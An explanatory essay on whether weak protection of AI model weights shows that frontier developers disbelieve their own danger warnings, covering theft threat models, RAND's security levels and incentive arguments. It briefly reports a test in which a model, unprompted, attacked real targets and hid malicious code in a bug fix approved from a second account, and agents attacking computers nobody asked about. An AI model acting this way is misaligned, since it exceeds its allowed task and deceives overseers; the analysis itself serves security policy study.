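# Model weight security as evidence of whether AI developers believe their models are dangerous

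## Model weights and what happens if they are stolen

A large AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable models of their time, spend enormous sums to produce these files. Several of their leaders have said publicly that models like theirs could help cause a catastrophe. If they believe this, one would expect them to guard the files closely, especially against hostile governments, which are the most capable thieves. Critics consider the companies' current protection weak and take this as a sign that the leaders do not believe what they say.

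In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says both companies can keep out criminal hackers but cannot reliably stop hackers who work for a government. The report made it more pressing to ask what outsiders can learn about leaders' beliefs from how a company protects its models.

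The critics' inference holds only if stealing a model's weights would add greatly to the danger. Otherwise, a leader could sincerely fear AI and still care little about theft. How much a theft would add depends on what the stolen file contains and what a thief could do with it.

### What weights are and where the copies sit

A model has an architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculation (which numbers to multiply by which, and in what order), and weights, which are the numbers that fill in the plan. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. During training, a computer program gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. The weights then contain whatever the model has learned,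 though nobody can simply read it off from them.

The US research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight theft supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate, focused on the weights because they are made using every expensive input to a model: chips, data and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a later RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), described technical leads that took years and billions of dollars to establish.

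All of that money goes into finding the right numbers, and storing them costs almost nothing. RAND put the size of a frontier model in the terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing that would alert the developer.

Developers also hold many copies of the weights themselves. During training the weights occupy the memory of thousands of chips, and engineers save full copies at intervals in case the hardware fails. Once the model is in service, each group of servers that answers customers needs its own copy. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on protection against states, said in a talk (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*) that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected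 developers to move them back into data centres. Anthropic has given this spread as one reason securing its weights is getting harder. The company expects to run on new computing capacity from many providers, some with less mature security than others, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is.

A developer could lock the file in a room with no network connection, but then it could not sell the model as an online service. Most people who use the weights, including most staff, don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing the weights. The file's size also helps the defender, because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold it. At ten megabits per second, copying out the same two terabytes would take more than eighteen days, which gives a security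 team time to notice. Anthropic began to limit transfer speeds in this way when it strengthened its protections in May 2025, though it called its limits preliminary.

### What a thief gains

Weight theft means copying a developer's weights without permission, by hacking, through an insider or by physical access. RAND argued that thieves then need only computing power and the model's architecture to use the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weight file.

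The thief's copy then runs on the thief's machines, without most of the safeguards on a commercial model, because those are not in the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists several such protections for its more capable Claude models. Separate programs read what goes in and what comes out, and block material that would help someone make biological weapons. Staff vet the customers who want an exemption from those filters. Contractors search criminal marketplaces for leaked access keys. The company can also close an account. All of these measures depend on customers reaching the model through the company, which a thief with the weights does not need to do.

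Anthropic restricted one of its 2026 models, Mythos 5, to invited users because it did so well in tests of hacking ability. It then released another, Fable 5, to the public. The two models have identical weights, as ai.rud.is notes, but Fable 5 runs behind broader filters. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model.

A stolen model keeps one safeguard, its training to refuse dangerous requests, because the effects of that training are stored in the weights. But a thief can remove the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This retraining costs little compared with the original training run. Thiergart ranked the loss of safety training and of control over who uses the model well above the loss of expensive intellectual property. Developers know that a model keeps its abilities without the refusals, because they test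 versions of their own models for dangerous skills with the safeguards removed.

Nor can anyone recall a stolen model. If a developer discovers that customers can trick a hosted model into giving dangerous help, it can change the filters for everybody at once. It has no such lever over a copy on someone else's disk. RAND counted one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024. (With an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, the developer has accepted this condition from the start.)

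### What a thief still lacks

Whoever steals a model still needs hardware to run it. A government using a frontier model across its ministries and army would need many advanced chips, and engineers able to run an unfamiliar system without the developer's internal software. A small group that wants help with one project needs far less, perhaps a few rented servers.

The thief also does not get the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that each year, better methods have roughly tripled what a given amount of computing can achieve, while the computing that goes into frontier models has grown about fivefold. Together, these trends increase effective computing about fifteenfold a year. At that pace, a stolen model is well behind the frontier within a year, unless the thief can build on it or steal again.

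Stolen weights lose commercial and strategic value as rivals develop better models. Their danger does not fade in the same way if the model can guide somebody through making a pathogen. A model that can do this in 2026 can still do it in 2029, and the danger falls only if defences against the pathogen have improved in the meantime.

### Distillation, misuse and stolen ideas

People often speak of AI "theft" when no one has taken any weights. The most common source of confusion is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it without permission by opening accounts and collecting answers in bulk, as three Chinese developers did to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The competitor ends up with a different model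 that has some of the original's abilities and, Anthropic expects, few of its safeguards. RAND includes distillation in its catalogue of 38 ways to get at a model's weights, because an imitation can serve some of the same purposes. But distillation should be kept separate from weight theft when judging a company's security, because a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still have its model's abilities copied through the answers it gives customers.

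People can also misuse a model through the developer's own service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which the company observed people abusing Claude, which it could do because they were using its computers. In an April 2026 incident, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. But the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, which it could not have done if the contractors had taken the weights.

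Thieves can also steal what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights", the training methods and design tricks that make models better or cheaper. Some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limits on outgoing data do not stop them. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A spy who had learned of it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. Stolen weights, by contrast, give the thief a finished capability at once but only some hints about how to build another, and they are useful even to people who could never train a model themselves.

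According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more closely, because closing each of these other routes makes theft more attractive by comparison.

### From theft to catastrophe

Of the ways a model could cause harm, developers have described its use in making biological weapons in the most detail. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic considered people without expert training who want to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. For scale, it cited an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19. It wrote that biological attacks by such people would be "a very significant threat model" without its safeguards. The work would take months, and they would probably need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or longer. Anthropic therefore worries less about jailbreaks that get one harmful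 answer past its filters than about jailbreaks that work every time without making the model less capable. Someone who stole the weights would have that reliable access, with no filters to get past and no account that could be closed partway through.

Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much a model without safeguards would help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, give or take 13 points. That is about 2.5 times as high, a little under the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger protection. Yet every participant made at least one error that would have made the plan fail, and the trial did not test laboratory work. Experts disagree about how much of the necessary skill comes only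 from practice in the laboratory. But the result may understate how much newer models would help, since Opus 4 dates from May 2025 and Anthropic did not repeat the trial on the stronger model it was selling by the time of the report. The company judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk of this kind "very low but not negligible", but it was judging models with filters in place. It also said that it gives its stronger protections to models when it believes that access to them could credibly raise the risk by an appreciable amount.

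Governments are the most likely to succeed in stealing well-guarded weights, but a government with a weapons programme already has trained biologists and little need of a chatbot that coaches beginners. For theft by a state to lead to a pandemic caused by an amateur, the state's hackers would also have to sell, leak or lose the weights to someone else. That could well happen, but any estimate of the probability of the whole path has to include this additional step.

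Large cyberattacks need no such step, because the thieves are already hackers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access and their normal safeguards off. In ten of the runs, according to ai.rud.is, a model acted against real targets outside the exercise. In the most serious case, with no criminal directing it, the model tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change. Anthropic thinks the main danger comes more from attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer people, at every stage of an operation than from new break-in techniques. A state with stolen weights could gain these advantages without the developer seeing any of its requests.

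### Who might steal weights

RAND sorts attackers into five classes and matches a security level to each. The third class covers the more capable criminal groups, which RAND describes as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend on the operation. These groups want something they can sell or hold to ransom, and they can turn to an easier victim if a developer's defences are good.

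RAND puts insiders in the same class, because defending against them takes a similar investment. An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who misuses access that the company legitimately gave them. They may not need hacking skill or a budget. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a passage from Anthropic's security standard that separates insiders by their access to the systems that process weights. A "basic" insider has no access to those systems, while a "sophisticated" one has standing access or can request temporary access. Sophisticated insiders are much harder to defend against, because they need the weights to do their jobs.

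A state attacker is a government's intelligence or military hackers, or a group working for them, and has far more resources than other attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RAND's benchmark for a standard operation by a leading state, which is 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. The top countries can mount more than 100 of these operations a year. For a state's few highest-priority targets, the benchmark is 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion. States can also tap communications networks and shield their hackers from prosecution. They can recruit insiders by bribing or blackmailing an employee or by getting their own candidate hired, so the insider and state categories overlap in practice.

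State intrusions often last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. So although no theft of a frontier model by a government has been announced, that is only weak evidence that none has happened.

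## The argument from weak security to weak belief

Getting from weak security to insincere leaders takes several steps, and any of them could fail. In full, the argument is:

1. Leaders of frontier developers say that a stolen model could help cause a catastrophe.
2. Governments want to steal these models.
3. Protection that would stop most of these thefts is possible.
4. A leader who believed that a stolen model could help cause a catastrophe would pay for that protection.
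5. The leaders have not paid for it.
6. So they do not believe that a stolen model could help cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true and the leaders know that governments are trying to steal their models.

Leaders do talk about catastrophe, but they connect it to theft more loosely than the first premise suggests. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the newest models already posed real risks to cybersecurity, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. He wanted the law to make developers protect their weights and work with the government against the most dangerous attackers. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. Zach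 Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety practices, noted in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that they did not say the same about states. He also wrote that they avoid discussing what happens if a state steals the weights and then sells, publishes or loses them. The companies therefore warn about extremists without connecting that danger to theft by governments, the kind of theft they are least able to stop.

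Few people dispute that governments want the weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer already. That is a judgement, but the argument requires only that governments are trying to get the weights. The companies seem to accept that they are. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to deal with foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

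Specialists disagree about whether a company can keep out the most capable states. If it can't, the argument fails at the third premise.

### Who has argued this way

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest to making the whole argument. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his June 2024 *Situational Awareness* essays, he wrote that the leading developers believed they were building the most powerful weapon in American history. "But they do not treat it as such," he added. He said they compared their security with that of other startups when they should have compared it with that of national defence projects.

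Yet Aschenbrenner did not conclude that the labs were insincere. He thought their plans for buying chips made sense only if they really expected AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He blamed the weak security on startup attitudes and commercial interests. He wrote that when the subject came up, people at the labs would agree that they would all end up in a bunker, and smirk. Someone who doesn't believe it could react that way, but so could someone who believes it and hasn't let it change how they work.

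Three months earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument for a different purpose. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research and compared AI with the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied that a project like that would vet its staff, watch them constantly and post armed guards around hardened buildings, as Fortune (2024) reported. He saw instead "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and wrote, without meaning it, that the government should nationalise OpenAI immediately. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, explains that his target was closed development and the people who defended it. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's secrets. Neither man was neutral, since Andreessen opposed the secrecy that Khosla was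 defending and Musk was suing the company.

Stein-Perlman's inference is more careful. He thinks almost all the risk comes from future models, and that today's practices are worth studying because they show how honest and transparent companies are and whether they are on track for safety. For example, xAI said its security would stop a motivated non-state thief, which Stein-Perlman called "very implausible". If he is right, xAI's statement is much better evidence of how candid the company is about its defences than of whether its leaders fear their models.

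The best-placed recent critic is Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her response in December 2026 to the reviews of the two companies' security. She said that the developers "could do a lot more" to protect themselves and should be required to. Given her experience, her remark is good evidence that better protection is possible and that the companies have not adopted it. She did not say that their leaders were insincere, and her call for a requirement suggests that she thinks the problem is one of incentives.

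Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, starts from the same mismatch and concludes that America should not let its developers push the frontier until they can keep out governments' hackers. These critics all say that the companies' conduct falls short of their words, but none quite says that the leaders disbelieve their own warnings. That further claim depends on the premise that leaders who believed the warnings would make the sacrifices that strong security requires.

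### How far weak security should move an observer

Many people accept that developers who believe their models are dangerous *should* secure the weights. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, recommends in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers do so before they build more powerful models. But the critics' argument depends on a prediction about what developers with this belief *would* do, and people often fail to act on sincere beliefs. For example, many homeowners who know that their street floods have no flood insurance.

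So it is better to treat weak security as evidence of disbelief than as proof. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that a company has weak security if its leader believes the warnings, divided by the probability that it has weak security if its leader doesn't. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

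Suppose that 100 companies have leaders who believe their models are dangerous and 100 have leaders who don't. An observer who knows nothing else gives each leader a 50% chance of being a believer. If weak security has a probability of 0.8 under a believer and 0.95 under a disbeliever, then 80 of the believers' companies and 95 of the disbelievers' companies have weak security. Believers lead 80 of those 175 companies, so learning that a company has weak security lowers the observer's estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 46%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.95, or about 0.84.

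Now suppose that believers usually protect their weights, so that the probability of weak security is only 0.2 when a believer runs the company and 0.9 when a disbeliever does. Then believers run 20 of the 110 companies with weak security, or about 18%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.22, so the critics have a strong case.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the figure for believers. If the observer keeps that figure at 0.8 and lowers the one for disbelievers from 0.95 to 0.9, the answer rises only from about 46% to 47%. Two people can therefore agree about how bad a company's security is and how disbelievers would act, yet draw very different conclusions because they disagree about how believers would act.

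The starting point also matters, and it need not be 50%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press (reproduced in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Another researcher, Evan Hubinger, agreed that the fear was sincere. These accounts are better evidence about researchers than about chief executives, though Coxon claimed to have heard the executives' fears too. An observer who trusts them might start at 80% or 90%.

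| Probability that a leader believes, before considering security | After, if weak security has probability 0.8 under a believer and 0.95 under a disbeliever | After, if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 18% |
| 80% | 77% | 47% |
| 90% | 88% | 67% |

In the same statements, Coxon also accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". On this account, the leaders are both frightened and reckless. If this one insider is right, weak security is much less surprising from leaders who believe their models are dangerous than the critics assume.

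### Why a believer might still not pay

The simplest reason is that most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose, again for illustration, that a security measure costs $5 billion and cuts the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. Stolen weights would have a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, of which the firm would bear $500 billion. Any theft, catastrophic or not, would also cost the firm $20 billion in lost business.

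| What the measure saves, on average | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (10% × 1% × the loss) | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Lost business (10% × $20 billion) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $12 billion | $2.5 billion |

The measure's value to society is more than twice its cost, but its value to the firm is only half its cost. (If the thief gains whatever business the firm loses, the value to society is closer to $10 billion, which changes little.) A leader who acts in the firm's interests will therefore reject the measure, even if they sincerely believe that a theft could lead to a $10 trillion disaster.

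The firm breaks even when the chance that a theft ends in catastrophe reaches 6%. If the leader counted everybody's losses equally, the break-even chance would be 0.3%. So an observer who sees the company refuse can infer that the leader's estimate is below 6% or below 0.3%, depending on whose losses the leader counts. A leader who thinks there is a 5% chance that a theft would end in catastrophe is very worried, but could still refuse if they counted only the firm's losses.

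Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes the same gap in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He points out that the public may never find out about a hack, in which case users and national security suffer but the company does not. That would shrink the $20 billion in the example and make the firm even less willing to pay. He also thinks the main drawback of security is lost speed. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute, and if a company keeps its research in separate compartments, fewer people look at each problem. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, told the *Financial Times* that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what staff can see. Brundage argues that with rivals only months behind, a company could not accept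 a measure that halved its pace or drove its researchers to a competitor.

Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A 10% slowdown could hurt one developer badly if its rivals don't slow down too, but the country would be better off if every developer accepted it, because 90% of the current pace with secrets intact is better than full speed with everything stolen. This explains why developers would skip demanding security measures much better than why they would skip easy ones. Aschenbrenner also says that most leading American developers rejected even basic precautions if they required any sacrifice. If that is accurate, it is stronger evidence of weak belief than the lack of extreme security, because a developer that believes its models are dangerous has little excuse for skipping a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice.

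The $5 billion example faces two obvious objections. The first is that a catastrophe might kill a company's leaders and their families, which gives them a private reason to care. But the measure in the example lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in a thousand. The second is that some of these companies say they don't behave like ordinary firms. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". A company that meant this would go by the $12 billion column and buy the measure. If it refuses, a critic can fairly say that its leaders are mistaken or insincere about either the danger or their own priorities, but can't tell which from the refusal alone.

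Even a leader who cares about everyone equally might refuse to pay for the measure if doing so would let a less careful rival take the lead. Stein-Perlman, who is no apologist for the companies, thinks a safety-focused developer should not be alone in adopting SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, partly because it would be under time pressure from less safe companies. In the example, the measure lowers the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. If falling behind raised the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by the same amount, it would cancel the measure's benefit to society from preventing catastrophe.

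The trouble with this defence is that any developer can tell itself that its rivals are worse. In another post on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman suggests that a company could show it is sincere by saying what security would be appropriate if it had no competitors, admitting that it falls short, and loudly asking for an arrangement in which all frontier developers improve together. This costs far less than SL5, so a believer who can't afford the security could still do it. Amodei's call for a law on weight security partly does this, but it is weak evidence of belief, because a disbeliever could make the same call at little expense and might even welcome a rule that burdened smaller rivals.

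Some people who worry about AI doubt that better security would help. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that a developer whose weights will soon be stolen has less to gain from winning a race. Jordan, in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, expects that if nobody could steal a model, whoever built AGI first would dominate everyone else. Someone who sincerely believes AI is dangerous could hold this view, but it poorly explains the companies' behavior. Their leaders would have to want thieves to take the lead they are spending billions to build, yet the companies are already racing and raise money by promising to stay ahead.

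### Which danger the leader believes in

"Believing that AI is dangerous" can mean at least three things: that today's models are dangerous, that later models will be, or that the harm will come through theft. A leader can hold any one of these beliefs without the others, and each gives different reasons to spend on security.

Anyone who thinks today's models would be dangerous if stolen should want strong security now. In 2024 only a minority, even among the critics, thought the models of the time were that dangerous. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wouldn't do much for China. Stein-Perlman likewise said in the AI Lab Watch post about companies' plans that strong security "isn't yet necessary". By June 2026 Amodei was describing the cyber risks as already here, so his own company can no longer argue that it's too early to need strong security against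 them, though it might still argue this about other dangers.

A leader who expects the danger to come from later models does not need very strong security now, but does need to start building it. Aschenbrenner thought that the infrastructure would probably take many years and require new hardware and differently designed data centres. Stein-Perlman thought that doing the work in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive, and wanted companies to be able to switch on SL5 quickly when they need it. To judge what such a leader believes, an observer should look at whether the company is hiring, designing and testing for a stronger system, since poor security today is rather weak evidence. A company that expects dangerous models within two years and has no such programme is much harder to excuse.

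Observers most easily take for granted the belief that theft is the route to harm. Amodei's warning of September 2026 described a disaster that a model could cause while its weights remained secure with the developer. The warning followed an incident in which a group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. As remedies, he proposed having outside evaluators work inside the companies and coordinating to slow the pace of progress.

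In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei said his main fear was that authoritarian governments would build models more powerful than America's, so theft was not the centre of his concern about China either. He asked for controls on chips, a crackdown on distillation and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Weight theft was not on the list, which is unsurprising because the statement was part of a debate about open-weight models. Still, someone with these priorities might reasonably spend the next dollar on alignment research (work on making models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend) or on lobbying for chip controls.

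People outside the companies combine the beliefs in similar ways. The blogger Scott Alexander says in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) that nobody currently knows how to align AI, yet he is neutral about developers giving weights away. He reasons that the big companies don't have things under control anyway, and that if they ever do, the best open-weight models will be about six months behind, which leaves time to prepare. His position shows that someone can fear AI without fearing the spread of weights. But his second reason depends on the six-month delay, which a thief would remove by copying the newest model.

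The main reply is that theft makes the other dangers harder to manage. Suppose a rival steals a model that greatly speeds up AI research. According to Stein-Perlman, the developer then can't put safety first without a serious risk that the rival will overtake it. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. He also regards security as the first line of defence against a model that escapes its developer's control, since many of the barriers that stop thieves would also stop a model from getting out. So a leader who fears only a model that acts on its own still has good reason to guard the weights, especially if, like Amodei, they are proposing to slow down.

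This reply strengthens the link between fearing AI and fearing theft, but a leader could still fear AI without fearing theft if they don't accept the further argument about races and lead times. Weak security is therefore evidence that the leader doesn't hold all of these beliefs, but it can't show which one they lack.

### Why strong security would prove little

If weak security is evidence that a developer doesn't believe its models are dangerous, strong security should be evidence that it does. In the first set of illustrative numbers, the probability of strong security is 0.2 if the developer believes this and 0.05 if it doesn't, so finding strong security would raise an observer's confidence that the developer believes it from 50% to 80%.

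But the figure of 0.05 assumes that disbelievers hardly ever protect their weights well, which is doubtful when the weights are the company's most valuable product. Jordan observes that if anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would make a profit by training one. Trading firms show that money alone can be enough reason to guard secrets well. People in that business told Aschenbrenner that they could give away enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out their firm's advantage over its competitors, yet these firms manage to keep their secrets.

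OpenAI's conduct has a commercial explanation as well. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company installed fingerprint scanners around its offices and isolated some of its systems. It did so after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it, and while Meta was competing with it for staff. A company that dismissed the risk of catastrophe would have had the same reasons to take these measures.

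Suppose, then, that a believer has a 0.6 probability of having strong security and a disbeliever has a 0.5 probability. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a company is a believer would rise to only about 55% after finding strong security. The same change weakens the critics' evidence, because the probability of weak security is now 0.4 for a believer and 0.5 for a disbeliever, so finding it would lower the observer's confidence to only about 44%. Critics who attribute good security to commercial self-interest have to accept this too. If self-interest is enough to make a disbeliever protect the weights, then a company that leaves them exposed is neglecting its own profits, and disbelief in catastrophe doesn't explain why. The more natural explanations are that protection is difficult, that it slows the company down, or that the managers are careless.

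An observer would have to look at spending beyond what commercial interest justifies to learn what a developer's leaders believe. In the $5 billion example, a leader who thought catastrophe impossible would still pay up to $2 billion to avoid losing business. A believer who counted only the firm's losses would pay up to $2.5 billion, and a believer who counted everyone's would pay up to $12 billion. All three would buy a measure that cost less than $2 billion, so an observer could not tell from the purchase what they believed. A developer would give much better evidence that its leaders meant what they said if it held back a profitable model until it could protect the weights, and lost more by waiting than it could expect to lose from theft.

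## RAND's five security levels

Whether a company's security is weak depends on who is trying to steal its weights, since a company that keeps out criminal gangs may still lose them to a government. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study of weight theft, grades security by the strongest attacker it can probably stop. Its five security levels run from SL1, which should keep out amateurs, to SL5, which might keep out a government that has made the theft one of its top priorities.

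### How the researchers built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier developers, eight of them in security, and another four had previously worked at such companies. The others were six government national security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The researchers thank, among others, Anne Neuberger, who criticised the developers' security in December 2026, and Jason Clinton, now Anthropic's deputy head of security. Since more than half of the experts had worked for frontier developers, the companies cannot easily claim not to know what protection against a state would require. One author, Dan Lahav, also has a commercial interest in the subject because he is the chief executive of a security company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

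*Securing AI Model Weights* defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money devoted to a single operation, and matches each class to a security level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
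| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100, including spies as well as hackers | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures for SL3 describe an outside group, since insiders rely on their access instead.

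The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A capable hacker group counts as a professional opportunist when it attacks without a particular target, and a leading intelligence service may run many standard operations but only a handful of top-priority ones. A company described as "vulnerable to state hackers" might therefore fall to a routine operation, or only to one on which a government spent years and up to $1 billion. The budgets also understate a state's resources, because they cover only the operation itself. A state can reuse tools and access it has built up over decades, so its next theft costs far less than a newcomer's would.

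The RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around it. The other five cover weaknesses particular to AI systems, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or planting of people inside the company. The vast majority of these attacks have succeeded in the real world. The researchers included a few because several experts reported real cases that had never become public.

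The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack, using five bands of 20 percentage points. Three of their estimates for getting help from inside a company show how the odds change:

| Attack | Amateur | Professional opportunist | Criminal syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
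| Extortion | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a candidate hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

The estimate for bribery jumps once the attacker is a criminal syndicate, which can afford to bribe someone. Getting an agent through a company's hiring process is harder, and the experts thought only states had much chance of doing it. Some other attacks need little skill, and the experts gave even an amateur a 40–60% chance of exploiting a known flaw that the company had been slow to patch.

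The researchers assigned protections to levels largely on the basis of these estimates. A defence against an attack first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scored above the bottom band for that attack. Defences against bribery therefore start at SL3, where companies first need an insider-threat programme. Defences against planted employees start at SL4, where the programme becomes more advanced and the company occasionally tests its employees' integrity. The researchers then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation, so the result also depends on judgement.

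Only states scored above the bottom band on nine of the 38 attacks. (The report's own counts differ, with eight in the main text and "about a dozen" in the summary.) A company that thinks only about criminals could reasonably ignore all nine, but it would then be open to states that use them.

### From SL1 to SL5

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has everything that SL1 to SL3 require.

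SL1 should stop hobbyists, as well as more experienced hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. Modern commercial software and cloud services include much of the protection it requires. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and the company restricts and records access to sensitive files.

A company at SL2 should be able to stop most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target. It keeps its weights only on servers, monitors the copies, and has outsiders review its defences. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were still on researchers' laptops, which would fall short of SL2. The level does not address insider threats, although Nevo and colleagues call insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

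SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The company now has to assume that an attacker may already be inside. Staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and more than one person has to approve sensitive actions. Two independent layers of security keep a single failure from exposing the weights. The company also monitors everything it buys, including air conditioners.

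SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading states. At the most critical points, dedicated hardware replaces software and general-purpose hardware, and it limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Where available, the company also uses confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. The number of independent security layers rises to four, and the company vets its investors. These measures reduce productivity and convenience much more than those at lower levels.

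SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Protection has to match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, with eight independent layers. Security also takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find a fault, even when a critical system fails. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also defined SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart its attackers, rather than one that "can likely thwart" them.

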